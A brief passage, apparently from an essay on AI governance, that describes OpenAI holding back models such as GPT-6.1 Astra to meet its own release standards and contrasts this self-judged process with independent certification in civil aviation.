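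OpenAI reports that the new requirements slow its releases, and that it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards. The company writes the case, sets the standard and judges the result, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision. In civil aviation, the manufacturer also writes the case, but the aircraft cannot enter service until a separate authority has accepted that case.
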